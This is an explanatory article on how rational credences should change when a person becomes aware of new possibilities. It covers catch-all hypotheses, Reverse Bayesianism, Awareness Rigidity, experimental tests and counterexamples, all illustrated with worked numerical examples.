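# Awareness growth: how credences should change when new possibilities appear

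## Learning a fact and discovering a possibility

Awareness growth happens when a person considers a possibility for the first time, as when a physicist hears of a new theory or a tenant realises that the landlord might sell the flat. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists study such changes because the standard theory of rational belief, Bayesianism, does not cover them. Bayesianism says that a person has a degree of belief, or credence, in each proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability. It has a rule for learning that a proposition is true, but none for becoming aware of a new proposition. In 2013 the economists Karni and Vierø proposed such a rule, Reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between old credences the same. Philosophers still disagree about whether rationality requires that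 rule or any other.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, introduce the problem with an example. A local cinema shows one international film each evening, and a filmgoer cannot find out which one without going there. She considers two languages, French and German, and two genres, thriller and comedy, which makes four possibilities. Then it occurs to her that her French and German are poor, so her enjoyment will also depend on whether the language is difficult. Each of the four possibilities splits in two, a change called refinement. Suppose instead that, with only the original four in mind, she realises that the film could be a drama. This adds two possibilities incompatible with the original four, French drama and German drama, a change called expansion.

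| Stage | Basic propositions | States |
|---|---|---|
| At first | French, German, thriller, comedy | 4: each language with each genre |
| After refinement | the same, plus high and low difficulty | 8: each of the four, at high or low difficulty |
| After expansion | the same as at first, plus drama | 6: the first four, plus French drama and German drama |

The table uses two terms from Steele and Stefánsson's formal model, "awareness context" and "state". A basic proposition, such as "the film is a thriller", contains no "not", "and" or "or". An agent's awareness context is the set of basic propositions she is aware of at a given time. Each way of marking them true or false that she regards as consistent is a state. Four basic propositions allow 2⁴ = 16 markings, but the filmgoer takes the film to have exactly one language and one genre, so she keeps only four. Adding the two levels of difficulty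 gives 64 markings, of which she keeps eight. Adding drama instead gives 32, of which she keeps six.

The model separates refinement from expansion by the length of states, meaning the number of basic propositions a state makes true. "French and thriller" has length two, and "French and thriller and high" has length three. Refinement lengthens at least some states, while expansion adds states and lengthens none. Counting states would not be enough to separate them, because refinement would also leave her with six states if only French films came in two levels of difficulty.

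In this model, the same sentence can correspond to different states in different awareness contexts. "Not a thriller" amounts to "comedy" at first, and to "comedy or drama" after the expansion. Even the tautology, which holds in every state and so has credence 1, includes more states than before.

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without more evidence or further reflection. People can therefore be unaware of a possibility because they lack the concept altogether, as early industrialists had no notion of a greenhouse effect on a global scale. They can also have the concept and fail to think of it. A conservationist who plans to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus knows what a pest is, but may not consider that the moth could become one. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha,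 I hadn't thought of that*, gives the everyday example of a diner who is choosing between three cuisines and has forgotten about the Mexican restaurant nearby.

In both conditions the possibility plays no part in the agent's decision, but the two may still call for different treatment when awareness grows. The diner can fall back on his earlier opinions about the Mexican restaurant, which he had thought was bankrupt, whereas the industrialists had no earlier view of global warming. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that a model should include an agent's dispositional attitudes to propositions they are unaware of. This proposal suits the diner's case much better than the industrialists'.

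### Why conditionalization gives no answer

The Bayesian rule for learning is conditionalization. Let P be the agent's credence function and let P_A be her credences after she learns A and nothing more. Then for every proposition B that she has considered,

P_A(B) = P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is above 0.

Suppose the filmgoer starts with credence 0.1 in a French thriller, 0.3 in a French comedy, 0.2 in a German thriller and 0.4 in a German comedy. Her credence in "French" is 0.4. If she learns that the film is French, her credence in "thriller" becomes 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 and her credence in "comedy" becomes 0.75.

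Steele and Stefánsson split the rule into two conditions. Certainty requires that P_A(A) = 1, which means she is now sure that the film is French. Rigidity requires that P_A(B | A) = P(B | A), so her credence in "thriller" on the supposition that the film is French stays at 0.25. Together, the two conditions are equivalent to conditionalization, because once A has credence 1, the credence in B equals the credence in B given A. The rule is conservative because Rigidity preserves the relations among the credences other than the one that the evidence changes directly, which Certainty covers.

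Rigidity also holds when the evidence is weaker. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey extended the rule to experiences that shift a credence without making it 1. If a half-seen poster raises the filmgoer's credence in "French" from 0.4 to 0.7, her conditional credences in "thriller" stay at 0.25 given French and 1/3 given German. Her new credence in "thriller" is therefore 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.275.

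Conditioning cannot give her a positive credence in drama. Let X, Y and Z stand for "thriller", "comedy" and "drama". Before the expansion, P(X or Y) = 1. Z is incompatible with both X and Y, and the credences of incompatible propositions cannot add up to more than 1, so if Z has any credence at all, it is 0. When she learns any A with positive credence, her new credence in Z is P(Z and A) / P(A). The numerator cannot be larger than P(Z), so her credence in Z stays at 0 however much evidence she conditions on. If she instead leaves Z out of her algebra, the set of propositions on which she has credences, then P(Z and A) does not exist and she cannot apply the formula.

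Refinement leaves a similar gap. The filmgoer has credence 0.1 in a French thriller, which she must now divide between high and low difficulty. A split of 0.05 and 0.05 obeys the laws of probability, and so does a split of 0.09 and 0.01. Her old credences include no conditional credence that favours either split.

Romanovskiy points out that the difficulty takes another form if we imagine the Bayesian agent as having credences in all possible propositions, including theories nobody has yet conceived. Such an agent's awareness cannot grow, because no possibility is new to it. Either way, the theory gives no guidance to a person who has just thought of a new possibility.

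Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, raised what became known as the problem of old evidence. Scientists often count facts they have known for years in favour of a new theory. The standard example is the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which supported Einstein's general theory of relativity. But if the evidence E already has credence 1, then P(T | E) = P(T) for any theory T, so E cannot raise the credence in T. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) disagrees, maintaining that a proper Bayesian analysis gives the Mercury evidence considerable weight.

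In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), John Earman stressed the other half of the difficulty, the problem of new theories. Wenmackers and Romeijn address this half first in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016). That order seems right, because a theory must have some credence before evidence, old or new, can raise that credence.

### Holding credence back for "something else"

One solution is to keep some credence in reserve. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding a catch-all, a proposition that means "something else, not yet described". If the filmgoer reserves 0.2 for "some other genre" and scales down the rest, she has 0.24 in "thriller" and 0.56 in "comedy". When drama occurs to her, she divides the catch-all into "drama" and "some other genre still". The old space already covers every new possibility, so what would have been an expansion is a refinement.

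Taken to its limit, the idea is to assign every hypothesis some credence in advance. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a universal class that already contains any reasonable hypothesis. Each hypothesis H has a prior credence of 2 to the power −K(H), where K(H) is the length of the shortest program that describes H. A hypothesis that looks new receives the prior credence it already had in this class, and the old evidence then applies to it in the ordinary way. This solves the problem formally, but only for an agent who is already aware of every possibility, which a person with limited awareness is not.

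Wenmackers and Romeijn give a version with a more ordinary reasoner, a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for *Salmonella*. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. The probability of that result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is careful and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, if it is careless. If she began with equal credences, conditionalization now gives the careless kitchen a credence of about 0.9999997. But five positives were very unlikely even with a careless kitchen, so she wonders whether the test strips were contaminated, which would have made five positives certain.

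The inspector takes this third hypothesis out of the catch-all, retroactively assigns it the same starting credence as the other two, and applies the evidence she already has. The contaminated-strips hypothesis is then 1 / 0.00032 = 3,125 times as probable as the careless-kitchen hypothesis. Old evidence has supported a new theory, and her credences have obeyed the laws of probability throughout.

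Wenmackers and Romeijn give the catch-all an unspecified credence τ between 0 and 1 and multiply the credence of every explicit hypothesis by 1 − τ. The unknown quantities cancel in the ratio between two explicit hypotheses, so the figure of 3,125 can be calculated without a value for τ. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept the drawback that all the inspector's definite conclusions are conditional on the truth being among the hypotheses she has thought of. The scheme may have a further drawback. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded bayesianism* (2022) proves that it loses a classical Bayesian guarantee of eventually converging on the true hypothesis, and offers a modified version that preserves a form of that guarantee.

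Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the agent can have the catch-all proposition in mind. To understand "everything else", she would need a universal set of possibilities from which to subtract those she can describe. By assumption she cannot describe all the members of that set, and the idea of such a set may not even be coherent. They also consider letting only the modeller use the catch-all, with the agent implicitly giving it credence 0. But this describes her from the standpoint of someone wiser, and the question is how she should reason from her own. It would not repair conditionalization either, since every part of a proposition with credence 0 also has credence 0.

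They object only to the claims that every rational agent must have a catch-all and that it must cover all the ways the world might be. They grant that people have credences in vague and abstract propositions all the time, and *Beyond Uncertainty* uses a more modest catch-all, "possibilities I may have left out", to model agents who expect to make discoveries.

*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024) argues the opposite, that orthodox Bayesianism handles awareness growth well and that the case against catch-alls fails. Most of de Canson's opponents object that nobody could sensibly assign a credence to a catch-all, because they do not know its content. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of the catch-all's "utter intractability". De Canson replies with the example of a person who is about to unwrap a book and has thought only of novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental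 literature, the recipient has good reason to expect something else, without any idea what. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may likewise be confident that the right one is still to come. Ordinary propositions can be harder to assess than these. The recipient may have no idea whether a novel is more likely than poems, and a layperson can wonder about supersymmetry without understanding what it is.

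Her deeper point is that the laws of probability require anyone with a credence in a proposition to have one in its negation too. An agent with credences in "novel" and "poems" therefore has a credence in "neither a novel nor poems", even if the agent never expects to learn of another genre. That proposition is already the catch-all, and it is as ordinary as "it will not rain". When the agent hears of short stories, she divides "neither" into "stories" and "something else". On this refinement view, all awareness growth consists of telling apart possibilities that the agent used to lump together, and the space of possibilities as a whole stays the same.

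This largely answers the worry about definition, because a person needs no inventory of genres to understand "neither a novel nor poems". It does not quite settle the dispute, which depends on what "not" ranges over. For de Canson it ranges over everything that is possible, and for Steele and Stefánsson over the states that the agent recognises at the time. The two readings differ for an agent who is convinced that every book must be a novel or poetry, because she recognises no "neither" possibility to divide. De Canson concedes the case but classes it as an instance of a much older problem, that Bayesianism expects people to recognise every necessary truth. That describes the mistake fairly, but it does not help someone who has made it and has just been handed a book of short stories.

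Even if the catch-all is coherent and the filmgoer has one, she still does not know how to change her credences when she thinks of drama as a possibility. This is because each row below the first obeys the laws of probability.

| | Thriller | Comedy | Drama | Other genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, before | 0.24 | 0.56 | – | 0.20 |
| P+, first option | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| P+, second option | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
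| P+, third option | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The first two options differ in how much of the reserve goes to drama. Earman worried that repeatedly drawing on the reserve would leave later theories with credences too small for them to be serious contenders. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this problem by leaving τ indefinite, but they admit that it returns once τ has a value. Even in their scheme, a new hypothesis's starting credence relative to the old ones has to come from elsewhere, such as base rates or a decision to treat all the hypotheses alike.

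The third option changes the ratio of "thriller" to "comedy" from 3:7 to 1:1. Conditionalization does not forbid this, because the filmgoer has not learned that any proposition in her old algebra is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn forbid it by adding a separate rule that preserves the ratios among the old hypotheses.

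## Reverse Bayesianism and Awareness Rigidity

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) derived the ratio rule from assumptions about how a person's choices before a discovery should relate to those after it.

### States built from acts and consequences

The model starts with a list of acts a person could perform and a list of consequences those acts could have. A state assigns one consequence to every act, so someone who knew the true state would know how each act would turn out. In a later paper, also called *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) give the example of an injured athlete who can take a painkiller or abstain. He is aware of two possible consequences, being ready to compete next month and not being ready until next year. Either act could have either consequence, so there are 2² = 4 states.

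Now suppose he realises that he might never compete again. Each act has three possible consequences instead of two, so there are 3² = 9 states: the original four and five new ones. This is an expansion. Karni and Vierø's example is Columbus, who presumably considered reaching India, turning back and sinking, but could not have considered finding a new continent.

If he instead discovers a new act, such as physiotherapy, he has three acts with two possible consequences each, so there are 2³ = 8 states. Each old state splits in two, depending on whether physiotherapy would make him ready next month or next year, which makes this a refinement. The invention of option trading was a discovery of this sort, because it gave investors a new way to reach gains and losses they already knew about.

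Karni and Vierø also cover cases in which a person discovers a link between a known act and a known consequence that he had thought could not be linked. For example, during the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, hospital doctors stood the legs of beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls, but the doctors did not suspect that the water had anything to do with the disease. In the model, a person who has not yet discovered the link can describe the states that contain it but gives them credence 0. The discovery therefore adds to the states he considers possible, but not to those he can conceive of. Strictly speaking, this is a change of mind and not awareness growth, and Karni and Vierø reserve the phrase "genuine expansion" for new acts and consequences.

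Discovering a link reverses ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose the athlete is sure that he cannot be ready next month without the drug, and has credence 0.5 in each of the two states that remain. Then he learns that rest might be enough. If he gives the two revived states 0.2 in total, the other two fall to 0.4 each. If he later finds out that rest would not be enough, he conditionalizes by removing the revived states and dividing the remaining credences by 0.8, which brings them back to 0.5 each.

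The theory's name comes from the same relationship. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, point out that a Bayesian who conditioned the new credences on the old set of states would get the old credences. Reverse Bayesianism runs this calculation backwards, from the old credences to the new ones.

### From preferences to ratios

Karni and Vierø follow a tradition in economics that infers credences from preferences between bets. They assume that at each level of awareness a person obeys the standard axioms of expected utility theory, so her preferences determine a unique credence for every state. Further axioms link her preferences before and after a discovery.

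Invariant risk preferences is the axiom that a discovery does not change how an agent ranks lotteries with known odds. If she preferred a sure €50 to a coin toss for €100 before the discovery, she still does afterwards. Karni and colleagues note that Dominiak and Tserenjigmid showed in 2018 that this axiom is redundant because it follows from the theory's other axioms.

The axiom of awareness consistency applies to new consequences. If two bets on the old states are extended so that both pay the same in each new state, the axiom requires an agent to rank the extended bets as she ranked the originals. Karni and Vierø compare it to the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two options should not depend on the cases where both give the same result.

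For example, suppose the athlete has credence 0.4 in one state and 0.3 in another. One bet gives him a 75% chance of a prize if the first state is true, and another gives him the same prize for certain if the second is true. He is indifferent between the bets because each has a 0.3 probability of winning. Neither pays anything in the five new states, so he must still be indifferent after the discovery. His new credence in the second state must therefore be 0.75 times his new credence in the first, so the ratio is still 4:3.

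The same argument works for every pair of old states. Karni and Vierø's first theorem is therefore that, for any old states s and t with positive credence,

P+(s) / P+(t) = P(s) / P(t).

If the athlete gives the new states a total credence of 0.2, his credences in the old states must sum to 0.8, and he multiplies each of them by 0.8.

| If he takes the drug | If he abstains | P, before | P+, after |
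|---|---|---|---|
| Ready next month | Ready next year | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Ready next year | Ready next year | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Ready next month | Ready next month | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Ready next year | Ready next month | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Five new states: at least one act ends his career | | – | 0.20 in total |

New acts need a different axiom because they split each old state into several new ones. Each old state s is replaced by E(s), the set of new states that agree with s about the old acts. Projection consistency requires that if two bets differ only in what they pay on old states s and t, the person ranks them the same way as two bets that differ correspondingly on E(s) and E(t). The second theorem is that P+(E(s)) / P+(E(t)) = P(s) / P(t). The sets for all the old states together cover every new state, so their credences add up to 1, and each set has the same credence as the old state it replaces.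 When the athlete thinks of physiotherapy, the state with credence 0.4 becomes two states whose credences add up to 0.4. The theorem allows him to split the 0.4 evenly or as 0.3 and 0.1.

Karni and Vierø restate awareness consistency to cover both the appearance and the disappearance of a link. Under their third theorem, the ratio of the probabilities of any two states stays the same if the person considers both states possible before and after the change.

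All three theorems show that, given the standard axioms, a person's preferences satisfy the linking axioms if and only if she keeps the ratios and her attitudes to risk. The theorems therefore translate the ratio rule into a rule about choices, but they do not prove that a rational person must follow it. Someone who rejects the ratio rule because she believes a discovery can favour one old state over another will reject awareness consistency for the same reason. It is also unclear how much of this anyone could observe, since most of the bets are imaginary and the athlete's only real options are to take the drug or abstain. Chakravarty and colleagues cite a criticism by Chambers and Hayashi, who showed in 2018 that the model makes no unique prediction about choices between the acts actually available after a new consequence is discovered.

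### How much credence the new states receive

The theory does not determine the total of 0.2 that the athlete gives the new states, or how he divides it among the five of them. If he had given them 0.5 instead, the old states would have fallen to 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, with their ratios unchanged.

Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesianism also leaves some credences open. Conditionalization determines how a person's prior credences change with evidence, but not which priors she starts with. Savage derived those priors from her preferences, and an observer can derive her credences in new states the same way once her awareness has grown. The comparison holds only in part. A Bayesian needs priors only once, and the evidence then settles every later credence, whereas a reverse Bayesian has to make a new, unguided choice at every discovery.

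Chakravarty and colleagues narrow the gap with an extra assumption, act independence, under which the consequence of one act carries no information about the consequence of another. Suppose again that the athlete has credence 0.5 in each of two states and discovers that rest might make him ready next month. If he also learns that this has probability 0.2, independence fixes his credences at 0.4 in each of the two old states and 0.1 in each of the two revived states. The assumption is plausible for some pairs of acts. For example, whether fracking contaminates groundwater probably has no bearing on whether imported liquefied gas explodes. It is much less plausible for the athlete, because a mild injury would make an early return more likely with or without the drug.

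Karni and colleagues relax a different assumption, that every old state remains possible after the discovery. In their version of the example, the athlete starts with credence 0.5 in "next month with the drug, next year without it" and 0.5 in "next year either way". He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive, which introduces the possibility that he will never compete again and rules out a return next month if he takes the drug. The revised rule preserves credence ratios only among the old states that remain possible. Here only "next year either way" remains possible, so there is no ratio to preserve, and the rule leaves open how he divides his credence between that state and the new one.

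They justify the revision by saying that evidence can falsify a hypothesis but can only support, not prove, a true one, so it is reasonable to eliminate some states and keep the probability ratios among the rest. This conclusion does not seem to follow, because evidence that eliminates nothing can still favour one possibility over another, as the half-seen poster favoured "French".

*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) allows the ratios between old credences to change by combining awareness growth with ordinary learning. In its model, a person first extends her credences to the new possibilities, keeping the old ratios intact, and then conditions on whatever else she has learned. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which conditioning changes nothing. The combined rule is more flexible but also harder to test, because an observer who sees only the final credences may find changed ratios even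 though the person followed the rule.

### From states to propositions

Karni and Vierø's theorems are about states and sets of old states. Philosophers usually work with propositions, and a proposition such as "the film is French" can be true in old and new states alike. In 2017 the philosopher Richard Bradley put forward a general principle for this setting: an agent's new credences, conditional on the old domain, should equal her old unconditional credences. Steele and Stefánsson call it Awareness Rigidity. They distinguish it from Reverse Bayesianism for basic propositions, which requires that

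P+(A) / P+(B) = P(A) / P(B)

for any two incompatible basic propositions A and B that both had positive credence.

The rule has to be limited to incompatible propositions. The filmgoer began with 0.4 in "French" and 0.3 in "thriller". Suppose she gives drama 0.2 and thinks that dramas are as likely to be French as the other films are. Her credence in "thriller" falls to 0.24 while "French" stays at 0.4, so the ratio between them goes from 4:3 to 5:3. This is reasonable, because a drama can be French but can't be a thriller. A rule that also covered compatible propositions would forbid almost any expansion.

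To state Awareness Rigidity exactly, Steele and Stefánsson have to say what "the old domain" is in the new awareness context. They take the propositions that were true in every old state and choose one that covers as few of the new states as possible. Call it T*. Awareness Rigidity is the rule that, for every proposition A the agent had already considered,

P+(A | T*) = P(A).

When the filmgoer thinks of drama, two candidates for T* are "French or German" and "thriller or comedy". Both were true in all four of her old states, but "French or German" covers all six new states and "thriller or comedy" covers only four, so T* is "thriller or comedy". Her credence in "French", given that the film is a thriller or a comedy, must therefore still be 0.4. When she thinks of difficulty instead, T* covers all eight new states and has credence 1, so all her old credences must stay the same.

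For old states, Awareness Rigidity and Reverse Bayesianism are equivalent. An old state lies entirely inside T*, so its new credence is its old credence multiplied by P+(T*). This factor is the same for every old state, so the ratios between their credences stay the same. However, Awareness Rigidity does not in general preserve the ratios between the credences of basic propositions.

Steele and Stefánsson show this with the special theory of relativity. Suppose a physicist has thought only of Newton's theory. She has credence 0.9 that the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving, and 0.1 that it is constant. Then she hears of relativity, which implies that the speed is constant, and gives the theory credence 0.5 (all three numbers are illustrative).

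| | P, before | P+, after |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's theory, speed depends on observer | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Newton's theory, speed constant | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Relativity, speed constant | – | 0.50 |
| Total for "speed depends on observer" | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Total for "speed constant" | 0.1 | 0.55 |

T* is the proposition that Newton's theory is true, and her new credence in it is 0.5. Given T*, her credence that the speed depends on the observer is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, and her credence that it is constant is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. These are her old credences, so she satisfies Awareness Rigidity, and her credences in the two old states are still in the ratio 9:1. But the ratio of her credences in the two basic propositions has changed from 9:1 to 9:11, so she now thinks the speed is more likely than not to be constant.

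The ratio of credences in two basic propositions stays the same only if the new states add credence to them in the old proportion. To keep the ratio at 9:1, the physicist would have to put 0.45 of her 0.5 credence in relativity on a version in which the speed of light depends on the observer, and the theory rules that out.

The reverse implication also fails. Suppose a refinement moves the filmgoer's credence in a French thriller from 0.1 to 0.12, in a French comedy from 0.3 to 0.28, in a German thriller from 0.2 to 0.18 and in a German comedy from 0.4 to 0.42. Her credences in the basic propositions "French", "German", "thriller" and "comedy" stay the same, so the ratios between them do too. But the ratios between her credences in the states change, which Awareness Rigidity forbids.

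This matters because the usual defence of Reverse Bayesianism is really a defence of Awareness Rigidity. Steele and Stefánsson quote Bradley, Wenmackers and Romeijn, and Karni and Vierø, who all appeal to the idea that attitudes conditional on the old possibilities should stay constant. That idea supports the ratio rule for states and for mutually exclusive scientific theories, the case Wenmackers and Romeijn discuss, but not for every pair of incompatible basic propositions. The relativity example therefore counts only against the broader version of Reverse Bayesianism, which covers all such pairs, and not against Karni and Vierø's theorems. If every possibility is refined, however, Awareness Rigidity keeps every old credence fixed and so implies the broader version. A counterexample of that kind would refute both principles.

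### Laboratory tests

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people actually keep the ratios, in two experiments that paid them for accurate estimates. In the first, 344 people in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn and estimated the probability of each prize. The urn held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, but the participants did not know these numbers. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, revealed that it contained a new prize, and emptied it into the first. The second urn held 15 balls, so the true probabilities of the old prizes fell from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.32 and 0.48, and their ratio stayed at 2:3.

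Participants gave the new prize some probability and lowered their estimates for each old prize by an average of 7.5 to 13.6 percentage points, depending on the prize and the group. In three of the four groups, the ratio between the estimates for the old prizes did not change significantly. In the fourth, where the experimenters had warned people that new balls might appear and the new prize was high, the change was statistically significant but very small. In all four groups, a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis that the ratio did not change on average.

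Individuals varied a good deal around these averages. Only 68 of the 343 people in the analysis kept exactly the same ratio, while 153 moved it in one direction and 122 in the other, mostly by small amounts. This is good evidence that people do not err systematically in either direction, but it does not show that most of them apply the rule.

In the second experiment, 174 people at the University of Warwick drew coloured marbles from virtual urns. After each draw they estimated how many of the 100 marbles had each colour seen so far, and how many had colours not yet seen. Becker and colleagues compared the ratios just before and just after a new colour appeared. None of the nine comparisons showed a significant change after correction for multiple tests. Many participants left all their earlier estimates unchanged, which a button on the screen made easy. They could do this because they had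 already set aside some marbles for unseen colours, so for them a new colour was a refinement of a catch-all, not an expansion.

Both experiments tested the rule where it is most plausible. In the first, participants could see that nobody had removed any of the old balls, and in the second the contents of each urn never changed. A new prize or colour therefore had no bearing on the relative probabilities of the old ones, whereas relativity bore directly on the two hypotheses about light. The published version of the research, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), partly fills this gap. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues again found no systematic departure from the ratios when the new situation contained elements of the old one. When a complete change of regime was possible, people eventually abandoned their old model for a completely different one.

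## Counterexamples and replies

The relativity example changed the ratio between two basic propositions but left Awareness Rigidity intact. Steele and Stefánsson describe an everyday expansion with the same structure. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had told him she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for him, which had not occurred to him, and he begins to doubt the affair.

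Suppose he started with credence 0.8 in an affair and 0.2 in warm friendship, and now has credence 0.5 that the two are planning a party. He assumes they would plan a party only as warm friends, so all of that 0.5 goes to friendship. If he halves his credences in the old possibilities, the affair falls to 0.4 and friendship rises to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The ratio between them goes from 4:1 to 2:3, and this seems reasonable. But conditional on there being no party, his credences are still 0.8 and 0.2, as Awareness Rigidity requires.

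### The simple-minded cinema owner

Awareness Rigidity is more vulnerable to counterexamples when a discovery refines every state, because the rule then fixes all the old credences. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate this by returning to the filmgoer who realises that the film's language could be difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language. She also associates easy language with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller.

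Suppose that this time she starts with credence 0.5 in "thriller" and 0.5 in "comedy". When she thinks of difficulty, her credence in low difficulty is 0.8. Her credence in "thriller" is 0.7 given low difficulty and 0.4 given high difficulty.

| | Thriller | Comedy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low difficulty | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| High difficulty | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Total, P+ | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1 |
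| P, before | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The ratio of her credences in the two genres has gone from 1:1 to 16:9, which violates Reverse Bayesianism for basic propositions. The change also violates Awareness Rigidity, which requires her credence in "thriller" to stay at 0.5.

Anyone who finds her reasonable must also reject projection consistency, Karni and Vierø's axiom for refinements. Before she thought of difficulty, she was indifferent between winning €100 if the film is a thriller and winning €100 if it is a comedy. The axiom requires her to remain indifferent, but she now prefers the bet on a thriller.

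Karni and Vierø's refinements come from new acts, and Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be defensible in such a limited setting. But a similar counterexample arises in that setting. Suppose that when the injured athlete thinks of physiotherapy, he remembers that the club's physiotherapist sees only players with mild injuries and has already offered him an appointment. An early return now looks more likely whether or not he takes the painkiller, so his credences in the old states should change.

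### Replies on behalf of the rule

A defender of Reverse Bayesianism can reply that the old propositions do not survive the growth in awareness. "They are having an affair" would then express one proposition before the man hears of the party and another afterwards, so no ratio between old propositions has changed. Steele and Stefánsson call this reply ad hoc and say that it makes the rule much less interesting. From the man's own point of view, he is still wondering about the same affair. Mahtani adds that if every growth in awareness produced a new set of propositions, the rule would have no content. Betting supports these objections, because if the filmgoer had bet on a thriller before she thought of difficulty, the same films would win her the bet afterwards.

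Another reply is that the filmgoer is only correcting sloppy reasoning. She knew what the owner was like, so she should have expected a thriller from the start. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she had most of what she needed for this inference but could not make it until she became aware that a film's language can be easy or hard. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, they add that even if her earlier opinions were flawed, it is unclear why she should preserve their ratios once she knows about the flaw. This seems right. If overlooking a relevant distinction always counts as sloppy, the rule covers only the undisputed cases, in which the discovery has no bearing on the old possibilities.

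The most serious reply is that the change happens in two steps, growth in awareness and then learning, and that only the learning alters the ratios between credences. The model in *Unforeseen Evidence* divides the change this way. Steele and Stefánsson reject the division as unmotivated, because the learning would be spontaneous and hard to rationalise.

To keep her credence in "thriller" at 0.5 after the first step, with the same conditional credences of 0.7 and 0.4, the filmgoer has to give low difficulty a credence of 1/3, because 1/3 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.5. In the second step she raises her credence in low difficulty to 0.8, and "thriller" rises to 0.64 by Jeffrey's rule. But her only reason for choosing 1/3 is that it keeps "thriller" at 0.5, and she receives no evidence between the steps, since she already knew about the owner.

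Even so, "unmotivated" is too strong. People often change their credences by working something out. Mahtani gives the example of a philosopher who has long been considering three propositions and then notices how they are related. The filmgoer's inference from the owner's character to the genre could be reasoning of this kind. Bradley (2022) takes this view in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* and says that such inferences should be modelled "downstream from the initial response to the growth in awareness".

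Bradley illustrates the initial response with a bettor who has carefully assessed two horses, Speedy and Steady, and then hears that a third horse, about which she knows nothing, is also running. Under Bradley's principle of conservatism, people should not revise an opinion without a reason, so the ratio of her credences that Speedy and Steady will win should stay the same. Bradley makes an exception if the horses' performance depends on how many are running, because the bettor has then gained information as well as awareness.

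Discovering a possibility and learning that it is true can have different effects on credences. Fuchs, Tešić and Hahn (2024), in *Testing the Maximum Entropy Approach to Awareness Growth in Bayesian Epistemology*, consider a woman who sees a wet lawn and concludes that it probably rained. She then hears that her neighbour has a sprinkler, and later that the sprinkler was on overnight. Their model gives her the most even credences that fit her information. Her credence in rain stays the same when she hears about the sprinkler and falls when she learns that it was on. In two experiments, people's answers were largely consistent with the model.

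But her credence in rain stays the same at the first stage only because the model holds fixed the probability that the lawn is wet after a dry night. If hearing of the sprinkler made her think that wet lawns are more common after dry nights than she had supposed, her credence in rain would fall at once. Similarly, when the man hears of the party, the mere possibility of it weakens his evidence for an affair.

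The two-step reply therefore rests on a real distinction, but it makes the ratio rule a weak constraint. A person need never hold the credences that the first step produces, and because the second step has no limit, a large enough Jeffrey shift can turn them into almost any others. The ratio rule then determines her final credences only when the new possibility gives her no reason to change the ratios. Keeping the ratios is a sensible default for the bettor, but the filmgoer cannot use the rule to work out whether she has a reason to change them.

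### The Other Tenant and The Other Tails

Mahtani found a different problem, which arises even if the new possibility brings no evidence. In The Other Tenant, a guest is staying with Bob, who rents a room in his landlord's flat. She hears singing from the shower and has credence 0.5 that the singer is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Bob is the only tenant she knows of, so her credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to her that another tenant might live there.

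If the ratio rule applies to all propositions, "tenant" and "Bob" must still have equal credences, because they were equal before. The other tenant's share is the difference between them, so

P+(other) = P+(tenant) − P+(Bob) = 0.

Limiting the rule to incompatible propositions does not help. "Landlord" and "tenant" are incompatible and cover every possibility, so both must stay at 0.5. "Landlord" and "Bob" are also incompatible, so "Bob" must stay at 0.5 too, which again leaves no credence for the other tenant. Conditionalizing later cannot fix this, because it never raises a credence of 0.

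The natural response is to lower the credences in the landlord and Bob while keeping them equal. "Tenant" then becomes more likely than "landlord", as it should if there may be two tenants.

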